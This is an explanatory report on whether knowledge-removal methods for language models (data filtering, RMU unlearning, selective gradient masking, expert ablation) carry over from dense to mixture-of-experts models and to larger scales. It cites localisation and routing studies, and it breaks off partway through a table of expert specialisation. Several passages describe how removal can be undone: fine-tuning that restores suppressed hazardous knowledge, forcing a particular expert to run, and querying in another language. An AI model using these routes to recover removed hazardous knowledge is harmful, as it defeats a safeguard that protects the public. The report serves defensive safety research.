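# Removing knowledge from dense and mixture-of-experts language models: do the methods transfer across architecture and scale?

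## What are dense and mixture-of-experts models, and what would it mean for a removal method to transfer?

Knowledge removal is a branch of AI safety in which researchers try to make a language model lose a chosen body of knowledge, such as methods for making a pathogen more dangerous, while keeping its other abilities intact. It matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set by training) for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter dangerous requests and train the model to refuse them. Once the weights are public, a user can remove the filters and train away the refusals, so the remaining protection is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge.

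Researchers developed most removal methods on small dense transformers, which use the whole network to process every piece of text. Many of the largest open models are instead mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a small learned function sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) tested selective gradient masking, a training method that confines chosen knowledge to parameters set aside for deletion. The models it tested were dense and had at most 254 million parameters. Mistral Large 4, released by the French company Mistral AI in October 2026, is an MoE model with about 1.05 trillion parameters. Success on small dense models is weak evidence that a method would work on a model like this, because both the design and the size are different.

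### The dense transformer block

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers called its hidden state. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, and each block changes them in two steps.

The attention step lets the vector of one token take in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings". Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix to get a longer vector of hidden units, applies a simple non-linear function σ to each unit, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length:

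MLP(x) = W_down · σ(W_up · x)

The block adds each step's output to that step's input vector. Current models often have a third matrix in the MLP, but the principle is the same.

In a dense transformer, every token passes through all of these matrices in every block. The smaller of the two main models in Shilov and colleagues' experiments has 2,048 MLP hidden units per block. With ordinary training, a model of that shape would use all 2,048 for every token, whether Spanish or English. The design doesn't reserve any part of the network for either language, so anyone who wants to delete one must first find or create such a part.

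### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention step and replaces the MLP with a set of smaller MLPs, the experts, together with a router that scores them for each token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoE*, describe a fully open model of this kind with 64 experts in each layer, of which 8 process any given token. The output of the layer is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest router scores,

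where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its gate weight, the share that its output gets in the sum. The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by x gives that expert's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

A toy layer with four experts and k = 2 shows the whole calculation. Let the token's vector be x = (1, 2).

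| Expert | Router row | Score | Probability | Gate weight | Output of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.609 | 0.731 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.136 | none | not computed |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.224 | 0.269 | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1.0 | 0.030 | none | not computed |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores. Their probabilities add up to 0.833, and dividing each by that sum gives gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The layer's output is therefore 0.731 × (4, 0) + 0.269 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54). The layer does not run experts 2 and 4 for this token. Not all models rescale the probabilities. The OLMoE formula uses the raw probabilities as gate weights, which would give (2.44, 0.45) here.

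The toy layer also shows that deletion is less simple in this architecture than in a dense one, because two ways of removing the same expert can pass different vectors to the next block. Deleting expert 1 along with its row in the router makes the router select experts 3 and 2, with gate weights of 0.622 and 0.378. If expert 2 produces (1, 1) for this token, the output becomes (0.38, 1.62), and much of it comes from an expert that had no part in the original calculation. If the weights of expert 1 are instead set to zero and the router is left unchanged, the router still selects expert 1, which contributes nothing, and the output is (0, 0.54).

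The router selects experts separately for every token in every layer. With 8 experts and 2 active, as in the open model Mixtral, there are 28 possible selections per layer. With 64 experts and 8 active, there are about 4.4 billion, as Muennighoff and colleagues calculate. The word "expert" can be misleading because nothing in the formula assigns an expert a subject. Experiments have to test whether experts come to specialize by subject.

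Without load balancing, a router may send most tokens to a few experts and waste the others. Developers therefore add a term to the training objective that penalises unequal use. In OLMoE this term has a weight of 0.01, and is added to the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and a smaller term that keeps router scores from growing too large. The balancing term can interfere with knowledge removal, because an expert reserved for virology should be inactive on most text, and the penalty discourages such unequal use.

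Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router selects. The model adds its output to those of the selected experts. Like the MLP of a dense model, a shared expert is used for every subject, so removing it can't delete just one. Muennighoff and colleagues found no benefit from shared experts and left them out of OLMoE, but other developers use them.

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes because most of its experts are unused for any given token. Total parameters are all the weights that a computer must store, and active parameters are those that process one token. A dense model has only one size, since all its parameters are active. OLMoE has 6.9 billion total parameters and 1.3 billion active. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Large 4*, lists 1.05 trillion total and 49 billion active for that model, so under 5% of its parameters process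 any one token. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, adds that the model sends each token through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared one, and that the active count rises to 52 billion if one includes the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens to vectors and back. The active share of the whole model is higher than the roughly 3% of experts selected because attention and the shared expert run for every token.

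### The vocabulary of removal

Every removal experiment needs a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is text representing everything the model should stay good at. In one of their experiments, Shilov and colleagues used short stories in Spanish as the forget set and the English originals as the retain set, which made it easy to see whether the model had lost the right knowledge.

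The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter its training data, for example by leaving out the Spanish stories. Researchers usually take a filtered model as the standard of comparison, because it was never trained on the unwanted text. With real data, however, somebody has to decide what counts as unwanted. Shilov and colleagues compared two filters for keeping biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter dropped only the articles a classifier labelled as biology, while the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The weak filter leaves in any biology contained in articles on related subjects, and the strict filter removes a good deal of harmless knowledge. They also cite a hazardous-biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues (2025) that caught 98% of the hazardous documents with a precision of 44%, so more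 than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Localisation means finding an identifiable subset of parameters that stores particular knowledge, or causing such a subset to store it. In the experiment with Spanish stories, that subset was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP hidden units in each block. Ablation means deleting such a subset or setting it to zero. If localisation has worked, zeroing those heads and units removes the model's Spanish and leaves its English largely unharmed.

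Unlearning starts from a model that has already finished training and changes its weights so that it loses the chosen knowledge. A common method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, so that its hidden states for text from the forget set move towards a random direction, while those for retain text stay close to what they were. After RMU on virology, a model would give confused answers about viruses and ordinary answers about history.

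Many researchers measure removal with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, report that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 83.2% on the biology part before any removal and 44.1% after RMU. The model therefore kept about a third of its original advantage over guessing. A low score alone proves little, because a model that had lost all its abilities would also score 25%. Researchers therefore report WMDP beside a test of general knowledge, most often MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. WMDP is also only a proxy, because it measures whether a model can pick out correct facts,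 and a person planning harm would need more from a model than that.

A model's score can fall because the model has stopped expressing knowledge that its weights still store, which is called suppression. For example, when Jin and colleagues gave the RMU-treated Qwen model 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, its score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, restoring more than nine-tenths of its original advantage over guessing.

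A relearning test checks for suppression by fine-tuning a model after removal and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. Any capable model can learn biology from biology texts, so the treated model should be compared with one that never had the knowledge. On the Wikipedia task, Shilov and colleagues found that the strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of forget text to reach the baseline's biology performance, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The sevenfold difference suggests that most of the biology was still in the RMU-treated weights.

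### Transfer across architecture and transfer across scale

A removal method transfers if it works on a new model as it did on the models it was originally tested on. This means that it removes the forget knowledge, preserves the retain knowledge, and keeps the model from quickly regaining the forget knowledge in a relearning test. The new model may differ from the original ones in architecture, scale, or both.

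Moving from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model adds a router. A method designed for an MLP that every token uses may fail if its edits cause the router to send forget tokens to experts that the method did not edit. The change may also help, because the feed-forward parameters are already divided among experts. Jin and colleagues use this separation in their method, which lets developers add experts to a trained model, train the router to use them for one subject, and later remove them.

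Increasing a model's size raises other difficulties, even among dense models. Larger models learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues point out that even a small amount of mislabelled text could then be enough to teach a dangerous capability, so a filter whose error rate is tolerable for a small model may not be good enough for a large one. Success on large dense models is not evidence that a method will work on a model with a router, and a test on a small mixture-of-experts model does not show whether the method would work on a larger one.

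In practice, architecture and scale tend to change together. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model, Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active. If a removal method developed on the 3-billion model failed on Mistral Large 3, a researcher could not tell whether the router or the size caused the failure. It is possible to vary architecture and scale separately, though. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* (2026) lists Mistral Medium 3.5 as a dense language model of 128 billion parameters, and OLMoE is a fairly small mixture of experts.

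| | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | OLMoE, 6.9 billion total, 1.3 billion active |
| Larger | Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion total, 49 billion active |

In this table, scale changes down each column and architecture changes across each row. The rows match models by size only roughly, because the size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total or its active parameters. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion total parameters and 6 billion active. The dense Mistral Medium 3.5 is about 8% larger than this model by total parameters, but about 21 times larger by active parameters.

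Researchers can match a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on total parameters, which equalises the memory they need and, loosely, their capacity to store facts. They can also match on active parameters, which equalises computation per token, or on training compute, which is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that had 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. The dense MLP had 8,192 hidden units, and each of the 64 experts had 1,024, so the 8 active experts together had the same width as the dense MLP. Both models trained on 130 billion tokens, so their training compute also matched. The mixture-of-experts model reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens. It still needed about half the training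 time, because storing the extra parameters slowed it to 23,600 tokens per second on each chip, compared with 37,500 for the dense model.

Two models matched in that way are not equally capable when removal begins, and the mixture-of-experts model may well contain more knowledge of the forget subject. If a method then leaves more hazardous knowledge in that model, the router may be the cause, or there may have been more to remove. Matching on total parameters has the opposite problem. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that OLMoE needs six to seven times less computation per token than dense models of 7 billion parameters, so with the same total training computation, such a dense model would process only about a sixth of the text.

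On MMLU, OLMoE scored 54.1%, close to the 54.9% of the dense OLMo-7B, which has the same number of total parameters, and far above the 32.1% of OLMo-1B, which has the same number of active parameters. These scores suggest that total parameters matter more for knowledge than active parameters, which would favour matching models on total parameters in studies of knowledge. But the three models had different training recipes, and better data could account for part of OLMoE's lead over OLMo-1B.

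The size of the removable part also depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. In each layer of OLMoE, one expert holds a sixty-fourth of the expert parameters, but an eighth of those used for any token routed to it. In a dense model, a reserved block of hidden units makes up the same share of the MLP by either count. The difference in scale that a method must transfer across also depends on the count. Mistral Large 4 has about 190 times as many active parameters as the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, and more than 4,000 times as many in total.

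## Where do dense and mixture-of-experts models store what they know?

Ablation can remove a fact cleanly only if the model stores it in one identifiable place and nowhere else. Researchers spent several years studying whether dense models store facts this way before they turned to mixtures of experts.

### Tracing facts in dense models

Most early evidence pointed to the MLP layers. In one influential account, each hidden unit of an MLP works like an entry in a memory, with its row in W_up as the key and its column in W_down as the value. When a token's vector resembles the key, the unit activates and adds its value to the vector. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", such units could add a vector that makes "Seattle" more likely. Dai and colleagues (2022) called the units responsible for a fact its knowledge neurons. They checked their choice of units by turning them up or down and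 observing whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

One neuron serves many facts, so a fact can't be removed simply by zeroing its own neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, point out that the smaller Gemma-2 model has 26 layers of 9,216 MLP neurons, or about 240,000, but was trained on some 2 trillion tokens, so it probably has far more facts to store than neurons. They compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many more units, few of them active at once. Ablating the features most active on a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 85%, while ablating the fact's knowledge neurons lowered it by 45%.

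Features locate a fact better than neurons do, but they are harder to delete because a feature is a pattern across many neurons and has no weights of its own in the language model. To ablate one, Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the activation without it and insert the result while the model ran. They also used features to guide permanent edits that erase private facts. These edits succeeded more often than neuron-based ones and did less damage to general abilities.

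Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced, looks for whole layers instead of single neurons. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and saves its hidden states. A new run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which in one example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Further runs keep the noise but copy saved states back in, at one token and a few neighbouring layers at a time:

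tracing effect = p(Seattle | noised subject, restored state) − p(Seattle | noised subject)

A large effect means the restored state carried information about the answer. Meng and colleagues found that the effects were largest, on average, in fairly early MLP layers, and they chose those layers for their editing method, ROME. ROME slightly changes W_down in one MLP, in effect writing a new key and value, so that the model completes the prompt with a different city.

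Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing results predicted where edits would work best. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, editing one of nine layers at a time. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME achieved 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

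They then tried four variants of the task, including erasing a fact without replacing it. Tracing results were most clearly related to success in a variant designed to imitate tracing by adding the same noise to the subject. Even in that variant, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

These results give reason to doubt methods that remove knowledge by first locating it. Suppose tracing points to layers 16 to 20, as it did for many facts in GPT-J, and an edit in layer 6 changes the model's answer. The edit leaves the weights in layers 16 to 20 unchanged, so the original fact may still be there, and fine-tuning could recover it. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence of removal. A strong tracing effect also doesn't show that deleting the weights at that point would remove the fact, because tracing measures where information passes through the network, and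 other weights may be able to supply it. This objection applies less to methods such as selective gradient masking, which control where knowledge is stored during training, so it doesn't have to be located afterwards.

Skills may be easier to locate than facts. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that a model needs for mathematics, coding, rhyming or swearing. They switched off random groups of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and fitted a linear regression that assumes only a few heads matter. This took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one at a time. In Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing the five heads with the strongest effect lowered scores on the target skill by up to 60% and left scores on unrelated tasks largely intact.

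Bair and colleagues found that a skill depended on particular attention heads, which is encouraging for ablation, and that larger models tended to be more localised, which is encouraging for transfer across scale. But those heads were not sufficient for the skill. A model that kept only them did poorly, so the skill must also depend heavily on other weights, which the ablation leaves in place. They also set out to study abilities that do not depend on factual recall alone, whereas hazardous knowledge of the kind that WMDP tests is largely factual.

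### The same measurements on a dense and a mixture-of-experts model

None of this work compared architectures, but *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did. It compared two open models from the same laboratory, the dense OLMo-7B and the mixture-of-experts OLMoE, which have about the same number of total parameters. Wang and colleagues used the laboratory's published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to follow OLMo over 600,000 training steps (about 2.5 trillion tokens) and OLMoE over 1.2 million steps (about 5 trillion tokens). They tested recall with 906 pairs covering 12 relations, such as a country and its capital or a word and its first letter. They measured recall with HIT@10, the share of prompts for which the right answer is among the model's ten most probable next tokens.

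To find the neurons behind an answer, they scored each neuron v by how much its output raises the log-probability of the correct token w when added to the token's vector x:

I(v) = log p(w | x + output of v) − log p(w | x)

If a neuron's output raises the probability of "Ottawa" from 2% to 3%, its score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The score for a neuron inside an expert is computed after multiplying its output by the expert's gate weight, so a neuron in an expert that the router did not select scores zero. This adapted measure is called Gated-LPI, where LPI stands for log-probability increase.

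OLMoE settled much faster than OLMo. Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of MLP neurons at each checkpoint and measured the overlap between consecutive lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either. In OLMoE, this overlap rose to 27% after 70,000 steps, dipped to 17.1% at 200,000 and then climbed to 44.2% by the end. In OLMo, it peaked at 10.2% and had fallen to 4.9% by 600,000 steps. The relative importance of whole layers settled sooner than that of individual neurons. Between 10,000 and 600,000 steps, the MLP layer profiles of any two OLMoE checkpoints had an average correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.54 for OLMo. Wang and colleagues report that OLMoE's profile settled within the first 100,000 steps, which at 4.2 million tokens per step is about a twelfth of its training.

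A stable set of important neurons is a convenient target for a removal method. Because the set settles early, a method that steers knowledge into chosen experts during pretraining should probably start near the beginning, before the model has arranged that knowledge differently.

Storage also looked more concentrated in OLMoE than in OLMo. Between checkpoints, the 1% of MLP neurons that gained most in importance accounted for 48.9% of all gains in OLMoE and 26.4% in OLMo. Yet when Wang and colleagues masked the most important components, it harmed OLMoE less than OLMo, contrary to what this concentration alone would suggest.

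| Components masked | Loss of recall in OLMo-7B (dense) | Loss of recall in OLMoE (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 16.46% | 0.06% |
| Ten most important heads | 50.43% | 9.44% |
| Top 1% of MLP neurons | 96.19% | 35.47% |

The attention result is more striking because OLMoE has only 256 heads, while OLMo has 1,024. Ten heads are about 4% of the total in OLMoE and 1% in OLMo, yet OLMoE lost far less. Inactive neurons, rather than spare copies of facts, may explain the neuron result. Only an eighth of OLMoE's expert neurons are used for any given token, so for many prompts some of the masked neurons may have been inactive anyway.

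Wang and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model spreads its knowledge over more components. The high attribution scores of its top neurons don't contradict this, because the score measures what a neuron adds while it is working and doesn't measure whether other neurons could do the same job without it. Spread-out storage makes a model more reliable, but it is a problem for someone trying to delete knowledge, because whatever protects the model from accidental damage also protects the unwanted facts. If almost two-thirds of recall remains after 1% of the neurons in OLMoE are removed, a removal method would have to find the rest of the knowledge too.

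OLMo's near-total collapse doesn't show that removal is easy in the dense model. The test measured recall over all kinds of relations, and the masked neurons may help to produce any answer. Useful removal has to take out one subject and leave the others.

The comparison also covers only one model of each type, and the two differ in more than the router. OLMo has 32 layers and OLMoE has 16. By the end of training, OLMoE had seen twice as many tokens, from a different mix of text with more code and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. The results are good evidence that these two models store facts differently, but weaker evidence that the router is the reason.

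### Shared experts, routed experts and their backups

A mixture-of-experts model could store knowledge in the shared expert, in the routed experts that the router chooses between, or in both. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this in Qwen1.5-MoE, using the same 12 relations and limiting which experts could run. Each of the model's 24 layers has one shared expert and 60 routed experts, 4 of which process each token.

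| Experts allowed to run | HIT@10 |
|---|---|
| Shared expert only | 0.03 |
| Highest-scoring routed expert only | 0.00 |
| Shared expert and second-ranked routed expert | 0.04 |
| Shared expert and highest-scoring routed expert | 0.82 |
| Shared expert and all four routed experts (normal) | 0.85 |

Neither kind of expert could answer the questions alone, but the shared expert and a single well-chosen routed expert together did almost as well as the full model. Li and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour, in which the shared expert does basic work, such as recognising that "Canada" is a country, and routed experts refine the result into "Ottawa". These results show that the two depend on each other, but not which one holds the fact, since a model can also fail when it loses a processing step that every answer needs.

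The attribution scores suggest that much of the knowledge is in the shared expert. It contained about 75 of the 100 most important neurons. An even spread would have given it about 50, because it is as wide as the four active routed experts together. When Li and colleagues extended the list to 300 neurons, the shared expert's share fell to 62%. Deleting routed experts to remove a subject may leave part of it in the shared one. Within the shared expert, different relations used largely different neurons. The overlap between the neurons for capitals and those for languages was typically below 5%. Removing a subject from a shared expert may therefore be possible, but it is the same task as removing it from a dense MLP, so the objections to locating facts in dense models apply.

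Li and colleagues also blocked, in three models, the ten routed experts most involved in each relation. They measured the damage with mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Country and language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
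| Name and birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Fruit and its inside colour | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |

Li and colleagues argue that Qwen1.5-MoE is more robust than OLMoE because it is deeper and has a shared expert, which OLMoE lacks. Three of these four relations fit that account, but on capitals Qwen1.5-MoE lost about 44% of its score and OLMoE 24%. (The abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, which is apparently the share of the score that remained.) Mixtral barely changed on most relations, even though ten experts are a much larger share of its 256 than of OLMoE's roughly 1,000. Mixtral has only 8 large experts per layer, so each one processes a wide range of text. Li and colleagues also suspect that Mixtral's developers made the experts by copying the MLPs of a dense model, which would leave them similar to one another.

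Deleting existing experts thus looks least promising in models with a few large experts and more promising in those with many small ones. Even in models with many small experts, most of the recall usually survived the deletion, and the experts were not specific to one relation. In Qwen1.5-MoE, expert 59 in layer 20 was among the five most important for capitals, languages and birthplaces, so deleting it to remove knowledge of capitals would probably also harm recall of languages and birthplaces.

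Another experiment shows that a mixture-of-experts model can fail to retrieve knowledge it still stores. Li and colleagues suppressed one attention head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE. The average gate probability of the top four experts fell by 54%, and mean reciprocal rank fell by 29%. When they forced expert 59 in layer 20 to run regardless of the router's choice, the model recovered 85% of its original score. Its weights had not changed, so an attacker who could find the right expert could also restore the answers by forcing it to run. Dense models can also suppress knowledge without losing it, but a router adds another way for this to happen.

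### Facts that a model recalls in some languages only

Li and colleagues note that much larger models, with 100 billion parameters or more, might behave differently. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied one model of that size, GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion total parameters, 12 billion active), and a smaller one, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have 128 routed experts per layer and use 8 for each token.

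Bandarkar and colleagues' method relies on a common failure, in which a model answers a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. The question might be which species people usually associate with the first stone tools. Because the question means the same in every language, an expert that is more active when the model answers correctly may be one that the model needs for the fact. They asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and recorded every expert's average gate weight. They excluded the first and last layers, which mostly handle the language itself, and experts that were very active on many different questions. They then subtracted each expert's usual weight in a language from its recorded weight, and kept up to 25 experts per question whose weights were significantly higher in the languages where the model answered correctly.

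To test the selection, they set the router scores of those experts to the lowest value in the layer, so that the router did not choose them, and asked the question again. In GLM-4.5-Air, switching off an average of 20.4 of the 5,760 routed experts made 48.0% of the correct answers wrong. In Qwen3, switching off an average of 16.7 of 6,144 made 35.5% wrong. Switching off equally many random experts made only about 5% wrong, and switching off the experts chosen for a different question made about 7% wrong. The selected experts therefore mattered much more for that particular fact than for factual questions in general.

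Switching off a tiny share of the experts made a large and specific difference, which favours removal, but over half of the correct answers survived. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions, and Qwen3 for 38 of 325. A person looking for hazardous information could ask in another language. Switching off the selected experts was also markedly less effective when a model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues speculate that well-known facts are stored more robustly. Their method cannot be used on facts that a model gets right in every language.

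They also found that switching experts off corrected a wrong answer in 3% to 4% of cases, more than the roughly 2% variation between repeated runs. They take this as a sign that the model can reach an answer by more than one route. If so, some of the surviving answers may have come through experts that the method didn't select. As with OLMoE's robustness, this matters for deletion because removing the usual route to a fact would leave the backup in place.

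A further difficulty is that most of the experts Bandarkar and colleagues found for a question were unique to that question and spread throughout the network. The 381 questions to GLM-4.5-Air averaged 20.4 experts each, or about 7,800 selections in total, which is more than the number of routed experts in the model. Deleting every expert that a few hundred such facts depend on would remove much of the network. However, those questions covered unrelated topics, and facts from one subject might share more experts.

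It is hard to say whether scale made the facts in GLM-4.5-Air easier to disable than those in Qwen3, because the two models come from different developers and the method found more experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air, using a different threshold. GLM-4.5-Air also has a shared expert, which the method cannot examine because the router never chooses whether to use it. As Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge, an expert that a model needs to retrieve a fact may not store it.

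### Forgetting and capacity

The router affects how a model stores knowledge in its weights as well as how it retrieves it. In a dense MLP, every training token can change every neuron, so new text may overwrite older facts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a token changes only the experts that process it, which might leave facts in the other experts intact. 杉本, 李 and colleagues at Tohoku University (2026) tested this idea in a conference paper that was not peer reviewed, *MoEアーキテクチャによる破滅的忘却の抑制効果の評価* (roughly, "evaluating how far the MoE architecture suppresses catastrophic forgetting").

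The experiment used three models of 0.95 billion total parameters that differed in how they divided the MLP. One had a single expert, which makes it equivalent to a dense model, and the others had 8 and 64, with 2 active. Each trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text and then on another 5 billion. The names tested were titles of Wikipedia articles that were common in the first portion and rare in the second, so that the second would do little to refresh them. In one test, the model received the 32 tokens before a name and was correct if the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it generated. This test used only the examples that a model got right at the end of the first portion, between 1,845 and 1,971 for each model.

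Early in the second portion, the score fell from 100% to around 85% in all three models, and models with more experts kept slightly more. Part of the fall probably reflects the selection, since some answers that were right by luck at one checkpoint would have been wrong at the next even without forgetting. A second measure compared the text a model wrote after a name with the original text, but it fluctuated too much to rank the models. Both measures later rose a little, which forgetting alone cannot explain. 杉本 and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models may forget less, but that their results are inconclusive.

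If the effect is real, further training on harmless text would be a less reliable way to remove hazardous knowledge, because much of that text would go to other experts. But confinement methods would be easier to apply, provided that the router sends all the hazardous text to the same few experts, because limiting which experts each token changes is already part of what those methods need.

Adding experts also gives a model more room for facts. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, held the number of active parameters fixed and increased the number of experts. Memorisation kept improving, while reasoning levelled off. They give a mathematical reason for the gain in memorisation. Suppose that a one-layer model must memorise an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n random sequences, with token vectors of length m. A dense model needs on the order of n parameters,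 all of them active. A mixture of K experts can divide the sequences so that each expert memorises about n/K of them. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

active parameters ≈ n/K + Km, total parameters ≈ n + Km

With a million sequences, vectors of length 100 and 100 experts, the mixture-of-experts model needs just over a million parameters in total, of which about 20,000 are active at a time. The dense model also needs about a million, but uses all of them every time. Experts therefore reduce the computation needed to look up a fact but barely change the number of parameters needed to store it.

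Jelassi and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. When trained to memorise a large phone book, mixtures of experts matched dense models with equal total parameters while using much less computation. They then trained both kinds on the same 65 billion tokens, largely educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia. At equal total parameters, the mixtures of experts roughly matched the dense models on world knowledge despite having far fewer active parameters, but did worse on commonsense reasoning. Using the same training data removes the main doubt about the MMLU scores of OLMoE and its dense relatives, and the result strengthens the case for matching models by total parameters in studies of knowledge removal. A mixture-of-experts model may therefore hold as many hazardous facts as a dense model that takes much more computation to run.

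In the construction behind the calculation, the router sends each sequence to exactly one expert, so deleting that expert would delete the memorised label and leave no other copy. But the router assigns sequences without regard to their content, so each expert would hold a random sample of everything the model had memorised.

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove by construction that a one-layer mixture-of-experts transformer can route every sentence of a task to that task's own expert. They define a task as a set of sentence patterns, such as "… is in …", and a table of facts, such as pairs of cities and countries. The expert's size depends only on the number and length of the patterns and the number of facts. They also prove that a one-layer dense transformer can give each task its own small group of neurons.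 Cleanly separated knowledge is therefore possible in either architecture, but whether it develops depends on training. In their experiments on synthetic data, training objectives that explicitly tied routing to the task matched tasks to experts much more clearly than standard objectives did.

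## Do experts divide the work by subject?

A developer could make a mixture-of-experts model forget biology by deleting a single expert only if that expert processed nearly all text about biology and very little other text. Researchers can check both conditions by running a trained model on text from known sources and counting how often the router selects each expert.

### Two ways of counting

Muennighoff and colleagues define an expert's domain specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens that it processes:

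domain specialisation = tokens from the domain that the expert processes ÷ all tokens from the domain

A domain here is a source or type of text, such as scientific papers or computer code. OLMoE routes each token to 8 of 64 experts, so if routing were uniform, each expert would process 12.5% of the tokens in every domain.

An expert with a high score may still process most of the tokens from every other domain. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) instead measure routing purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over all experts. They point out that no measure of specialisation is widely accepted yet.

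The two measures can disagree. Suppose a test text contains 1,000 biology tokens and 9,000 others:

| Expert | Biology tokens processed | Other tokens processed | Share of all biology tokens | Biology's share of the expert's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 4,500 | 90% | 17% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

Deleting expert A would disturb half of the other text, while deleting expert B would disturb none of it but leave 900 biology tokens passing through the model as before. A clean removal needs an expert, or a group of experts, that scores high on both measures. Even high scores show only which experts process the text. The same caveat applies here as to the attribution studies, because an expert can matter for a subject without storing its facts.

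### Words and subjects in standard models

OLMoE's router sends distinctive kinds of text disproportionately to particular experts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that one expert in the first layer processed nearly every token from scientific papers, while the router spread tokens from a general web crawl much more evenly. Mixtral's experts showed almost no specialization by domain in any layer, which fits the suspicion that they began as copies of one dense MLP.

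Preferences for a domain may really be preferences for its words. Muennighoff and colleagues also measured vocabulary specialisation, the share of a given token's occurrences that the router sends to one expert. These are some results from layer 7 of OLMoE, counting only the top-ranked expert for each token:

| Expert | Examples of tokens, with the share of occurrences sent to this expert |
|---|---|
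| 7 | "Jesus" 98%, "God" 90%, "pray" 81% |
| 43 | "Iraq" 95%, "Lebanon" 90%, "Egypt" 86% |
| 3 | "brother" 91%, "daughter" 78%, "father" 72% |
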